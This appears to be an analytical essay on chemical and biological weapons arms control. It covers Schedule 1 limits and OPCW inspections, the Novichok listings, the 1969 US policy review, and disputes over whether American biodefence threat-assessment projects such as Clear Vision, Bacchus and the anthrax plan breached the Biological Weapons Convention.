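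Inspectors recorded no uncertainties in the 200 industrial inspections of 2024, though they found issues needing further attention in 11 and asked for more information in 108. The published figures do not show how many of these concerned Schedule 1 sites. States declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2023. The convention calls for both the sending and receiving governments to report each transfer. Both reported 28 of them, and only the recipient reported the other.

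The number of states has not changed since then. OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) records that 21 of the 24 met the October 2025 deadline for declaring their plans for 2026. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that Belgium, Finland and Serbia followed within about a month. The 24 include China, India, Iran, Pakistan, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, although Russia filed a declaration on transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2024.

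Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections a year, but it planned only 210 for 2026. India called for a return to 241 in 2027 (India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025)). A shortage of inspections would probably affect Schedule 1 sites least, because there are so few of them.

### One tonne against a stockpile and against a murder

Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons after joining the convention, and the OPCW has verified the destruction of all of it. The one-tonne ceiling is about one seventy-thousandth of that amount. The ceiling works well against the danger of a chemical campaign of the kind the Cold War stockpiles were built for, because an army could not fight one with a single tonne, and a state seeking that capability would need plants, storage sites and filling lines that are hard to hide.

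The one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals does very little to prevent murder. In February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. North Korea is outside the convention, but the amount used would not have stood out even if the country had been a member. Assassins need milligrams, and a tonne contains a billion milligrams. Even a hospital laboratory that stays under 100 g may lawfully make far more than a killer would use.

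In a May 2018 interview with the *New York Times*, Ahmet Üzümcü, then head of the OPCW, suggested that legitimate protective work needs roughly five to ten grams. On that estimate, the defence ministry in the example would need to justify its 60 g, and the 10 kg limit for the further protective facility would be a thousand times even the higher figure. The estimate calls for caution because, in the same interview, Üzümcü said that the attackers in Salisbury, England, might have used 50 to 100 g of nerve agent. The OPCW soon corrected him, saying that it could not determine the amount but that it was probably milligrams.

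The OPCW's records of old stockpiles contain firmer evidence. Over the 26 years to July 2023, the states that were destroying their weapons withdrew a combined 2.913 tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes, although each could have acquired a tonne every year. This total understates their use because it excludes what their facilities newly produced. Still, it suggests that the ceiling is well above what most programmes want, and that the drafters set it high enough to avoid quarrels over legitimate needs.

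### Novichok

Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret during the last decades of the Cold War. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, disclosed the programme in the early 1990s. The agents were not on Schedule 1 when the convention took effect in 1997, and Russia never declared them. The convention still banned them as weapons under the general-purpose criterion, but the rules of Part VI did not apply to them.

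At least two countries later made small amounts for defence. In 2016 Iranian chemists reported synthesising five agents of this type to record how they appear in laboratory instruments, and the data went into the OPCW's reference database. Laboratories need such data to identify a poison, so this work helped every country that might have to investigate an attack. In May 2018 the Czech president, Miloš Zeman, said that a military institute in Brno had made a small amount of one such agent the previous November, tested it and destroyed it. Czech intelligence services disagreed over whether that agent should count as Novichok.

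Zeman spoke two months after the Salisbury attack. On 4 March 2018 a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died in July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. Russia denied it and suggested the agent might have come from one of several other countries, including the Czech Republic.

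The small Czech programme thus became material for an accusation, and Prague had no international record of it to cite. If Novichok agents had been on Schedule 1 in 2017, the Brno institute could have made its sample only at one of the country's two permitted protective sites. The government would have declared the amount made, its purpose and how much was left, and OPCW inspectors could have checked the declaration. This would not have proved who attacked the Skripals, but it would have made the suggestion about Brno much easier to answer.

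The parties closed this gap in November 2019. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) describes the decision as the first change to the chemical lists since the convention took effect, and says it added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. Two of the families and the individual chemical are Novichok-type agents. The additions came into force in June 2020, and OPCW (2020) told governments that the existing Part VI duties, including the declaration of facilities, would apply to the new chemicals.

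If the additions had come earlier, they would have done less to expose the people who supplied the Salisbury attackers. Routine inspections cover the sites that governments declare. A state that makes a few grams for its intelligence service can leave the laboratory out of its declarations, and the rest need not look odd. The convention's remedy is the challenge inspection, which lets any party demand a visit to any other at short notice. The visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it. According to the OPCW's background paper, no state had requested one as of October 2025. Even a challenge inspection would need a place to start, and a laboratory for gram quantities can fit into an ordinary building.

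The listing does change the argument once a sample is discovered. Before 2020, a government caught with a small Novichok sample could have said that it was for defence, and its accusers would have had to dispute its intentions. Now protective work on the listed agents is lawful only at declared sites, so a sample that a government made for protection anywhere else is itself a breach. The government could still call the work research and claim the exemption for small laboratories. The Iranian synthesis shows how plausible that claim could be, since producing reference data is research in the ordinary sense and also serves protection.

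Schedule 1 also has gaps. In August 2020, two months after the additions took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight over Siberia. The OPCW later confirmed that his blood and urine contained a nerve agent similar to the newly listed chemicals but not itself listed. Using it as a weapon was just as unlawful, because the general-purpose criterion does not depend on the schedules. But laboratories that make it have no Schedule 1 duties until the parties amend the list again.

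### The law-enforcement exemption

The exemption for police work has no one-tonne limit, single-facility requirement or yearly production report, but states must declare which riot control agents they hold. These are chemicals outside the schedules that irritate the senses or disable people, with effects that soon disappear. Most are tear gases. According to the OPCW, 137 parties had declared such agents by the end of 2024, and 53 had declared that they had none. The main restriction is in Article I of the convention, as reproduced by NACWC, which prohibits parties from using riot control agents "as a method of warfare".

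For years the parties disagreed about whether the words "law enforcement *including* domestic riot control" allowed anything stronger than tear gas. The issue arose in practice in October 2002, when Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages. The drug ended the siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia regarded the operation as law enforcement. Critics feared that armies would develop such drugs under the pretext of police use and later use them in war.

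In December 2021 the parties decided, by 85 votes to 10, with Russia voting against, that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Supporters argued that nobody can control the dose when a crowd breathes in a drug, so an amount that calms one person may kill another.

The 2021 decision limits police work by method, rather than by amount and place as Part VI does for protective work. Quantity limits would have been hard to apply because hospitals use related drugs every day and a police store would look much like a medical one. The decision does not cover drugs that police might deliver in other ways, and it creates no declarations or inspections. It is also an agreed understanding of the convention, which opponents can contest more easily than an amendment. A state that wanted to develop incapacitating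 drugs could still justify the work more easily as policing than as protection.

### Yearly reports on protective programmes

Part VI covers the Schedule 1 chemicals that protective programmes use, but most protective work involves none. Armies, for example, train medics, buy protective suits and write evacuation plans. Article X affirms that states may research, develop and acquire means of protection. Its paragraph 4 requires every party to send the OPCW information about its programme each year, to make such programmes more transparent.

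Compliance with the annual reporting duty is poor. OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) lists 69 of the 193 parties as having reported in 2025, 17 of which said they had no programme. Since 1997, 165 parties have reported at least once and 28 never have. Most governments do not report every year even though the duty is binding, unlike the confidence-building measures under the biological treaty, which rest on a political agreement.

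The missing reports matter most where a country also makes Schedule 1 chemicals. Of the 24 states that declared production sites for 2026, six do not appear among those that submitted Article X reports on protection in 2025: Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Serbia, Singapore and South Korea. There may be innocent explanations, such as a late form or a facility that does only medical research. Inspectors can still visit the facilities of all six and check the amounts, but without an Article X report, other governments have less information to judge whether those amounts suit the country's defensive needs. Inspectors do not check the Article X reports that do arrive.

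## Why research on protection needs knowledge of attack

Before an army issues a gas mask, it wants to know that the mask will stop what an enemy might use. Tests with harmless substitutes can partly show this, but someone eventually has to test the mask, or a piece of its filter, against a real agent. Governments have used this reasoning for decades to justify keeping agents and studying them as weapons. The reasoning has no obvious limit, because a tester who knows which agent an enemy has will next want to know how the enemy would deliver it.

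### From the defence to the weapon

The argument starts from the need to test protective measures, which is clearest for vaccines. Doctors cannot expose volunteers to a lethal disease to see who survives, so researchers vaccinate animals, expose them to the microbe in a challenge test and compare them with unvaccinated ones. A vaccine that protects against infection through a cut may fail when the animal breathes the microbe in. As Leitenberg points out in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, a vaccine developer can therefore argue that the animals should be exposed to the agent in the form that soldiers would face. The laboratory then has to prepare it in that form.

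Mask makers can do more of their testing with substitutes. A harmless vapour or dust will reveal a leak around the face, but it will not show whether a nerve agent seeps through the rubber or how soon it exhausts the filter. A detector has to distinguish the agent from pollen, dust and ordinary bacteria, and its designers must know how small an amount is dangerous, or the alarm will come too late. Researchers can do much of this work with a harmless relative of a dangerous microbe, but someone has to check at least once that the two behave alike.

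These tests are useful only if the tester has chosen the right agent, and information about other countries' biological weapons is poor. In a 1969 summary, staff of the White House's National Security Council described American intelligence on the subject as "necessarily very limited". Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, counts about thirty microbes that the open literature describes as suitable for mass-casualty weapons. Most national programmes concentrated on ten to fifteen, but some Iraqi and Soviet choices surprised American experts.

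A wrong guess about which agent an attacker will use is expensive, because most biological defences work against only one. According to Koblentz, a new vaccine takes eight to ten years and $300 million to $400 million to develop, while a state can turn a microbe into a weapon in two or three years. Defenders who wait for proof of a threat before developing a vaccine will therefore usually have it too late.

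Finally, defenders have to move from studying an agent to studying how it would work in an attack. According to Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, they need to understand how readily the agent infects people, how ill it makes them, whether it can evade the immune system or resist drugs, and how release into the air affects it. Enemark adds that a weapons developer would have to master the same subjects.

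Supporters of such work say nobody can test a bulletproof vest without a bullet. Leitenberg replies that bullets already exist and no treaty bans them. A laboratory that makes a new agent to test a vaccine adds to the world's supply of dangerous agents, and if nobody else had thought of making that agent, the laboratory has also created the threat the vaccine is meant to counter.

The argument is therefore much stronger for an agent an enemy is known to have than for one a defender has imagined. It also depends on how specialised the defence is. Enemark suggests putting more effort into drugs and vaccines that work against many microbes, and into systems that detect and counter any new disease quickly. Such defences would reduce the need to guess what an enemy might use, though their developers would still have to test them against something.

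### What Washington decided in 1969

American officials accepted the argument long before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. A Department of the Army document quotes an official letter from the War Department era, in which the writer warned that "no proper defense can be prepared without a thorough study of means of offense". The writer favoured giving the work to a civilian agency, partly to keep the public from suspecting that the War Department meant to use the weapon. But the writer did not rule out offensive use, adding that American reprisals were "perhaps not beyond the bounds of possibility".

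The question came up again in 1969, when the Nixon administration reviewed its chemical and biological weapons programmes. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird recommended the review in April because he expected criticism of them, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. By the autumn, one option was to give up biological weapons and keep only research.

The National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), the minutes of a discussion on 30 October, shows how hard officials found it to say what defensive research would include. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the United States would need offensive weapons to test its defences. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked whether this meant that purely defensive research had no point, and Vannoy agreed. This argument suited the Joint Chiefs,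 who wanted to keep a full biological arsenal, but officials who disagreed with them about the arsenal also accepted much of the argument.

Kissinger then asked how anyone could tell the two kinds of research apart. Edward Proctor of the CIA answered that a defensive programme would not prepare for mass production. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, said that it would generally leave out engineering development, the work that makes quick production possible. By either answer, a defensive programme could learn a great deal about a weapon as long as it did not prepare to make it.

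Even a research programme would need some production. Ronald Spiers of the State Department said that some facilities would have to make agents for testing defences, and Vannoy said that a plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, was already making biological agents for research at about $5 million a year. Spiers estimated that moving from research to production would take two to three years if the country started from scratch. Vannoy conceded that in wartime the country might shorten this by adapting commercial plants.

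The group asked for a revised paper that would clarify the distinction. The result, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), went to the National Security Council on 10 November. According to a passage that Leitenberg quotes, its contributors agreed that even a purely defensive programme would require some offensive research, but that defensive and offensive programmes still differed. A defensive programme would emphasise basic and exploratory research on all aspects of biological warfare, together with warning devices, medical treatment and prevention. An offensive one would emphasise mass production and weaponisation (turning an agent into a usable weapon), and would settle on standard designs for new weapons and agents.

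Nixon's decision followed on 25 November. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) renounced all methods of biological warfare and confined the American programme to research and development for defence, such as immunisation and safety measures. It also allowed research into those offensive aspects of agents "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required".

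The word "necessary" was the only limit on this permission. The memorandum did not explain the word or name any research that would exceed this limit, and it left out the background study's contrast with mass production and weaponisation. It ordered a committee of senior officials to review the programme every year, but those officials belonged to the government that ran the programme.

The decision was also hard to reconcile with the British draft treaty, which banned research aimed at production. At the October meeting, Kissinger had asked whether offensive research for defensive purposes would be consistent with the draft, and Spiers had said no. The National Security Council's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* advised that the United States could support the draft only if it restricted its own programme to defensive research.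 The memorandum dealt with the problem by endorsing the draft's "principles and objectives" and leaving its specific provisions for later study. The final treaty did not cover research, which removed the conflict.

The Army soon tested the limits of this permission. In September 1970 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in the *Washington Post* that the Army's first list of defensive projects included a significant effort to develop virulent strains of new agents and then find defences against them. One official said this sounded very much like what the Army had been doing before. Hersh's article, which Leitenberg quotes at length, relied on unnamed sources, some of whom clearly opposed the Army, so the account may be one-sided. But the memorandum would not have settled the dispute, because the Army could call the new strains necessary and its critics could call them a weapons programme.

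Later official statements sometimes omitted the qualification. In January 2002 the Defense Department told the public that the government had ceased "all offensive biological research" in November 1969, although the memorandum had not ordered this. That July, R. V. Swamy, an Indian defence official, said more frankly that India had tested some biological and chemical agents, that it needed small amounts to develop safeguards, and that no convention prevented this.

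### The Dugway aerosol laboratory

The argument reached the US Congress in 1984, when the Reagan administration asked to build a large aerosol test chamber at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. An aerosol is a cloud of fine droplets or particles. The chamber would have had the highest level of biological containment, which laboratories use for the most dangerous microbes.

Senator James Sasser wrote that the plan raised important questions about the country's potential to test and produce offensive biological weapons. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger replied that the Pentagon would not use the chamber to develop such weapons and had no intention of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. But he said that to make sure protective systems worked, "we must challenge them with known or suspected Soviet agents".

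Weinberger answered a question about what the chamber could do by saying what the Pentagon wanted it to do, so both men could have been right. His words "or suspected" also greatly broadened the justification for the chamber, because the Soviet Union might have had many more agents than American intelligence could confirm.

The Senate rejected the proposal. According to Leitenberg, the debate was mostly about whether microbes might escape, and less about the treaty. An Army advisory board later considered the question "Is the Army engaged in offensive BW activities?" In its 1987 report, the board responded by analyzing public attitudes and how the Army might improve them, and added only that members who had received classified briefings could perhaps say more. The Army announced the plan again in 1988, which led three congressional subcommittees to hold a joint hearing that May.

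Leitenberg reports that two similar chambers began operating around 1992 at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, where the Army had adapted chambers once used for testing chemical munitions. Staff worked with harmless substitutes first and were to move on to dangerous microbes later. The United States did not mention these chambers in its yearly reports to the other parties to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Senate's refusal in 1984 had stopped one building but had not decided whether a defensive programme should do this kind of testing, and the later work attracted less attention than an open request to Congress.

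### How far a protective reason reaches

A weapons programme usually passes through several stages between the first experiments and a weapon an army can use. A defensive programme has some reason to do the work of each stage, but the reason is weaker at the later stages.

| Stage | What a defender can learn | When the protective reason becomes doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | How an agent causes disease | Rarely, since civilian medicine asks the same questions |
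| Agent characterisation | How dangerous an agent is and which treatments work | When researchers make the agent more dangerous |
| Challenge testing | Whether a vaccine, mask or detector works | When the tests go beyond any plausible attack |
| Production | Nothing in itself, but it supplies the tests | When output exceeds what tests or vaccines need |
| Munitions | How an enemy's weapon would release an agent | When the copy would work as a weapon |
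| Field trials | How defences perform outdoors | When the trial releases a harmful agent |

Colonel David Huxsoll, who had directed the Army's main medical biodefence laboratory, gave Congress a similar account in May 1989. He accepted that defensive and offensive programmes use very similar laboratory techniques in basic research. After that, he said, the work diverges. A vaccine developer tries to weaken or kill the microbe, whereas a weapons developer tries to make it more harmful, needs far larger amounts, and must work out how to store and deliver it. Huxsoll classed research on increasing virulence and on methods of dissemination as forbidden. Enemark also reports that he called it "absurd" to make new pathogens merely to test treatments.

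Huxsoll's line is stricter than the one in the 1969 background study. The study associated offence with mass production and weaponisation, but Huxsoll objected to some experiments that need only a few test tubes. Article I does not mention research, so the convention does not clearly support him there, although a laboratory that creates a more dangerous agent also has to justify possessing it. His line also fits the logic of protection better. A defender who studies an existing microbe learns about a danger that already exists, but deliberately making a microbe more dangerous creates a new danger, unless an enemy has made the same microbe too.

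Large-scale production is harder to justify as protective. One specialist told Leitenberg that finding 50 or 100 pounds of agent would be a definite sign of an offensive programme. A working munition is at least as hard to justify, because most tests of filters and vaccines do not need one. Leitenberg thinks one could plausibly draw the line where experimenters first combine an agent with a munition or dispersal device, presumably even if they use a harmless substitute for the agent. Open-air trials with harmful agents come at a later stage, and the parties to the convention have already declared that such trials breach it when they lack a permitted purpose.

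Some people with long experience of weapons programmes would look for the first signs of an offensive programme as early as the development phase. This is hard without an agreed boundary between research and development. A laboratory that prepares an agent in a form soldiers could inhale could describe the work as part of a vaccine test, while a suspicious neighbouring state could call it weapons development.

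### Whether only intent separates the two

So much of the early work is the same for offence and defence that many scientists and officials have concluded that only its purpose can distinguish the two. Leitenberg came close to this view in a 1970 study written at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for a congress of microbiologists in Mexico City. He had some laboratory experience and thought it might be possible to tell offensive from defensive research. But he found that how an observer judged a project depended largely on what the observer knew or suspected about the "intent" of the national programme around it.

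He later objected that his own conclusion was circular. Suppose an inspector finds a military laboratory studying whether a microbe can overcome a vaccine. She will see a test of the vaccine if she trusts the government, and a search for a weapon that the vaccine cannot stop if she distrusts it. She is examining the project to learn what kind of programme the country has, but she can interpret the project only by assuming the answer.

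Suspicions of offensive work can be mistaken, as a German case shows. In 2001 a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, accused the German army's medical laboratories of crossing into offensive work, partly because one of them had a bacterium with added antibiotic-resistance genes. Leitenberg found that the strain had come from a Swedish defence laboratory with the genes already in it. Researchers there had added the genes as markers, a routine way to track genetic changes, not to make the bacterium resist treatment. The group later accepted that an aggressive intention "can surely be excluded", though it still wanted the bacteria destroyed.

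According to the *Washington Post*, witnesses at the 1988 hearing on Dugway agreed that the main distinction between permitted and prohibited research was the researcher's intention. Leitenberg comments that any state asking another to explain its programme would reject this answer, and that the United States would be among the first. The witnesses' version is also weaker than Leitenberg's, because a researcher's purpose can differ from the government's. A scientist may want to protect soldiers from anthrax while the general who pays for the vaccine wants to protect them from his own weapon. Enemark recounts that before the 1991 Gulf War, American officers became worried about an Iraqi anthrax attack partly because captured Iraqi soldiers had antibodies against the disease.

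A government can make some use of intent when judging its own research. A minister can question the staff, read the secret files and cancel a project that nobody can connect to a defence. Foreign governments, which are the ones that need reassurance, cannot do this.

In their 1988 book *Gene Wars*, the writer Charles Piller and the biologist Keith Yamamoto made the most systematic attempt to judge American research from the outside. They examined summaries of 329 biotechnology projects that the Defense Department had funded between 1980 and 1986, and picked out the 86 that seemed most explicitly offensive. They then assigned possible offensive uses to each, often more than one. In their view, 51 of the 86 could contribute to new agents, 23 to agents that defeat vaccines and 14 to agents that are harder to diagnose, while only five concerned delivery through the air.

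The 86 projects had stated goals that were defensive, such as developing vaccines, isolating toxins and improving diagnosis. According to Leitenberg, any manager of biodefence research would answer the charge about vaccines by saying that a government must know whether its vaccines work and whether an attacker could overcome them by simple means. If it never checks, it may send troops into battle with a vaccine that an enemy has already learned to defeat.

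This reply explains why a defender would study a vaccine's weaknesses, but it does not show that all 23 projects were necessary. Piller and Yamamoto's count does not show the opposite either. They did not explain in their book how they decided that a project had offensive potential, and Leitenberg repeatedly asked them for more detail without success. They also had no comparison group. Civilian researchers use many of the same techniques against cancer, AIDS and other diseases, so a similar search of civilian projects might also have found a large share with possible offensive uses. The study does establish that a government could fit a good deal of useful weapons research into a list of respectable medical projects.

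### Tests that do not rely on intent

Quantity is the easiest of the alternatives to apply, and Article I already uses it. A few grams may be enough for challenge tests, so such tests would not explain a stock of tonnes. The main objection is that a small stock is a poor guide to what a state could do soon. The officials of 1969 thought that a country with only a research programme could reach production within two or three years. Quantity is also hard to interpret at vaccine plants, because making doses for thousands of people can require large amounts of the microbe. Leitenberg notes that a military arsenal needs much more, but an outsider who sees only the equipment may not know whether a plant is making vaccines or weapons.

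A ban on work with delivery devices would cover the step that most clearly distinguishes a weapon from a sample, and would leave most medical research alone. Defensive researchers could object that a detector has to work in a real cloud, and that different devices produce different clouds. The CIA used this kind of argument to justify building its model bomblet. Test chambers meet part of the need without a munition, but they produce much of the same knowledge. The ban would therefore still allow a state to learn how an agent behaves in the air and build the weapon later.

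Secrecy is a different kind of sign because it concerns a state's behaviour rather than the contents of its laboratories. Several people who had worked in British, American, Swedish and Russian biodefence told Leitenberg that openness was the key to removing doubts, by which they meant showing a site to any foreign visitor and explaining the work there. But honest defenders have secrets too, since a published list of the microbes that defeat an army's vaccine would help an attacker. Enemark reports a compromise proposed by the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker, in which governments would describe their programmes in general terms and withhold the technical details. This would expose a laboratory that a government had not explained, but it would not reveal whether the description of a declared laboratory was false.

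Secrecy can also harm the defence it is meant to protect. Koblentz argues that it weakens civilian control over biological programmes and leads states to misjudge what their opponents can do. A government that hides its defensive work gives its rivals a reason to prepare for the worst, and their preparations then appear to justify the original work.

In the early stages of research, when quantities are small and there is no weapon to find, the best test of whether the work is protective is probably whether it responds to a known threat. Susan Wright, a historian of biological weapons policy, argues that nobody can reasonably justify making a particular engineered microbe without evidence that someone poses a threat with it. Tucker adds that scientists who imagine an enemy's next weapon tend to imagine what they would build themselves, a mistake he calls "mirror-imaging". So many modifications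 are possible that a defence against the one scientists guess may be worthless against another.

The argument against this test is that it delays defensive work. If a vaccine takes eight years or more to develop, a state that waits for firm evidence of a threat may have no protection when it is attacked. The evidence may also be secret, in which case other countries would have to trust the government's word about the threat, much as they would about its intent. Congress nevertheless adopted a version of the test after the 1989 hearings, when it restricted the Army's medical biodefence laboratory to microbes on the Defense Department's own list of threats. Many of the laboratory's researchers then moved to civilian health agencies.

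## The dispute over American threat-assessment projects

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and says it has had no weapons programme since. Its Western critics mostly accept this, but they object that American agencies, in the name of defence, have copied a Soviet germ bomb, built a small production plant and planned to make an anthrax strain that might defeat a vaccine. Officials call such work threat assessment, which means studying, and sometimes reproducing, a suspected enemy weapon to learn what a defence must withstand. This work is the hardest case for the protective exemption because the dispute would remain even if every official had told the truth about its purpose.

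### What the CIA kept after 1969

According to Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, it emerged in 1975 that the CIA had kept a large collection of pathogens and toxins for its own use, despite Nixon's order to destroy all American stocks. This was the first known breach of his policy, and it was unrelated to threat assessment. While the United States still had an offensive programme, a special unit at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research centre in Maryland, had developed agents for the CIA, including some for assassinations.

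Under the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since that March, even a small sample needs a permitted purpose, and keeping poisons ready for covert operations would not be one. The amounts in the collection were fairly small, so an inspector who judged by quantity alone might have taken it for a defensive laboratory's.

In December 1975 Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum on what the convention allowed. According to Tucker's 2004 essay *Biological Threat Assessment*, it permitted work on protection, "including vulnerability studies" and the development of masks, filters, detectors and decontamination systems. It did not mention making new pathogens or new ways of turning agents into weapons, and Tucker concludes that later projects exceeded its limits. The agencies could reply that a list introduced by "including" is not complete,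 and that Nixon's 1969 memorandum had already allowed any offensive research necessary for defence.

This mattered little for about twenty years, because the programme was fairly open and the Pentagon described its threat studies in unclassified reports to Congress. In the late 1990s, as fear of terrorism grew, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies began doing some of the work in secret. Tucker says nobody informed Congress of the change, but the CIA maintains that it briefed the appropriate committees about its own part of the work.

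### The three projects

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) disclosed three secret projects in the *New York Times* on 4 September 2001.

| Project | Sponsor | Purpose | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision, 1997–2000 | CIA | To learn how a Soviet bomblet would perform | CIA lawyers, then several departments under a White House lawyer |
| Bacchus, 1999–2000 | Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon | To see whether someone could build a small production plant unnoticed | The Pentagon did not report it to the White House |
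| Anthrax strain under Project Jefferson, planned in 2001 | Defense Intelligence Agency, also part of the Pentagon | To test the American vaccine against a strain first made in Russia | Pentagon lawyers; final approval in October 2001 |

Clear Vision began with reports that at least one country was trying to buy Soviet bomblets, miniature bombs that release germs. The CIA tried to obtain one and, when that failed, had a replica built. Battelle, an Ohio research contractor, ran two sets of tests on it with a harmless substitute for the germs. Intelligence officials stressed that the device lacked a fuse and other parts of a working bomb.

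The CIA's lawyers approved the project because its purpose was defensive. The White House learned of it only after it had started. Some of President Clinton's aides doubted that the benefits justified the risks, but the joint review found no violation and the work continued. Leitenberg reports that a State Department legal adviser dissented from the approval. Miller and colleagues describe a State Department objection after the tests ended in 2000, when officials debated the question again without reaching agreement. The objector argued that the ban on developing or acquiring weapons covers even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. The CIA ended the project during Clinton's last year in office but still claimed the right to run such tests.

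For Bacchus, Pentagon experts bought ordinary commercial equipment and assembled a germ factory in the Nevada desert. They wanted to know whether the purchases, construction or production would reveal the plant. According to Enemark, it produced about two pounds of harmless bacteria. The protective purpose is clear, since an intelligence service trying to find a terrorist's factory has to know what signs to look for.

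The anthrax plan arose from a Russian experiment, published in 1997, in which a modified strain overcame Russia's own vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon had just decided to give American soldiers a different vaccine and wanted to know whether the strain would overcome that one too. It asked Russia for a sample, which the Russians repeatedly promised but did not send. The CIA then drew up plans to reproduce the strain but hesitated, because it had no specific report that an adversary was turning it into a weapon. According to Leitenberg, the Army's medical biodefence laboratory had also declined to repeat the work because it might infringe the convention. In 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency took over the plan.

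On the day of the disclosure, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, told reporters that nobody in the United States had yet made the strain and that the legal reviews completed so far had found the plan lawful (International Information Programs, *Transcript*, 2001). The Pentagon meant to go ahead once the remaining reviews were finished, and Leitenberg dates its final approval to mid-October. Enemark writes as though the strain already existed in early 2001, which Clarke's statement contradicts. He says the plan was to make a gram or less.

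Clarke also said that all the work had gone through "a heavy consultation process" across the government. But officials from the Clinton years told Miller and colleagues that the White House had not known the full scope of the projects and that nobody had briefed the president on them. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council staff member responsible for biological weapons had not heard of two of the three projects. One former senior official conceded that somebody should have checked whether the projects were consistent with the country's treaty commitments. Only Clear Vision had a review that went beyond the sponsoring department, and that review started late.

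### Aerosol chambers and anthrax powder

The United States left all three projects out of the yearly biodefence reports it sent to the other parties. It also left out three aerosol chambers. Two of them, with volumes of 70 and 155 cubic metres, were at Edgewood Arsenal. The third was at the Nevada Test Site, and according to Leitenberg, the government had converted it in about 1998 from a chamber for conventional explosives. The inspection protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 would have required states to report any aerosol chamber of 5 cubic metres or more.

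American reports covered only some of the work done by the Defense Department and its contractors, and none done by the CIA or the Department of Energy, which runs several large national laboratories. The government may have relied on the wording of the form, which asks about facilities that devote "a substantial proportion" of their resources to biodefence. A large laboratory with one aerosol chamber could be left out under that wording. A paper from a meeting of British and American military officials in November 2000 went further, claiming that in the United States the relevant treaties did not apply to the Departments of Justice and Energy. Leitenberg calls this ludicrous, and he is right, because Article I binds each "State Party" as a whole.

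It also emerged that Dugway Proving Ground had kept producing dried anthrax powder since 1969. Staff reportedly killed much of it with radiation before using it in experiments. Leitenberg asks why they had not used a harmless related bacterium instead, if dead anthrax was adequate. Vaccine tests do not explain the powder either, since researchers use liquid anthrax for those. In 2002 the Defense Department told the *Washington Post* that its staff might use live agents to work on vaccines, protective clothing, detectors and decontamination. It said the quantities were "generally small" but that it set no numerical limits on them, although the treaty the United States had signed thirty years earlier restricts agents by "types and quantities".

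### Whether a single munition can be protective

Clear Vision raises the sharpest legal question, because the protective exemption in Article I covers agents but not weapons. An administration official told Miller and colleagues that the treaty allows research on both microbes and germ munitions for "protective or defensive purposes", which extends the exemption to the paragraph on weapons.

A better argument for the CIA was that the device had no fuse and its makers had designed it for a test. Enemark answers that a rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. He also cites the treaty's preamble, in which the parties say they are determined "to exclude completely the possibility" of anyone using biological agents as weapons. Tucker reports that critics gave a practical reason for the stricter reading. If a state could claim a defensive purpose for its munitions as well as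 its agents, it could collect every component of a weapon, and other governments would have no way to judge its compliance.

James Leonard, who led the American delegation when the treaty was negotiated, has been cited on both sides of the dispute. Enemark cites him as saying that the convention was never meant to legitimise making delivery devices for defence. In 2001, however, Leonard told Miller and colleagues that research on munitions could be justified, depending on the specifics, and that the secret work as they described it was "foolish, but not illegal". Perhaps he thought an incomplete model did not count as a delivery device. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, was harsher, calling the administration's view of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation" (quoted in Brugger 2001, *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*).

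The missing fuse is a weaker defense for the CIA than it appears, because Article I also bans development, and engineers usually develop weapons through partial models. The replica also performed the most important function of a germ bomb, spreading its contents, which the tests were meant to study. Clear Vision therefore looks like a probable but small breach, though a lawyer could reasonably argue the opposite.

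The other two projects are easier to defend. Enemark questions whether Bacchus was legal because the Pentagon had assembled everything it needed except a dangerous microbe. But the treaty's paragraph on weapons hardly covers fermenters, and using harmless bacteria does not breach its paragraph on agents. Enemark thinks the anthrax plan was closer to lawful than Bacchus, but the treaty's wording suggests that Bacchus was closer.

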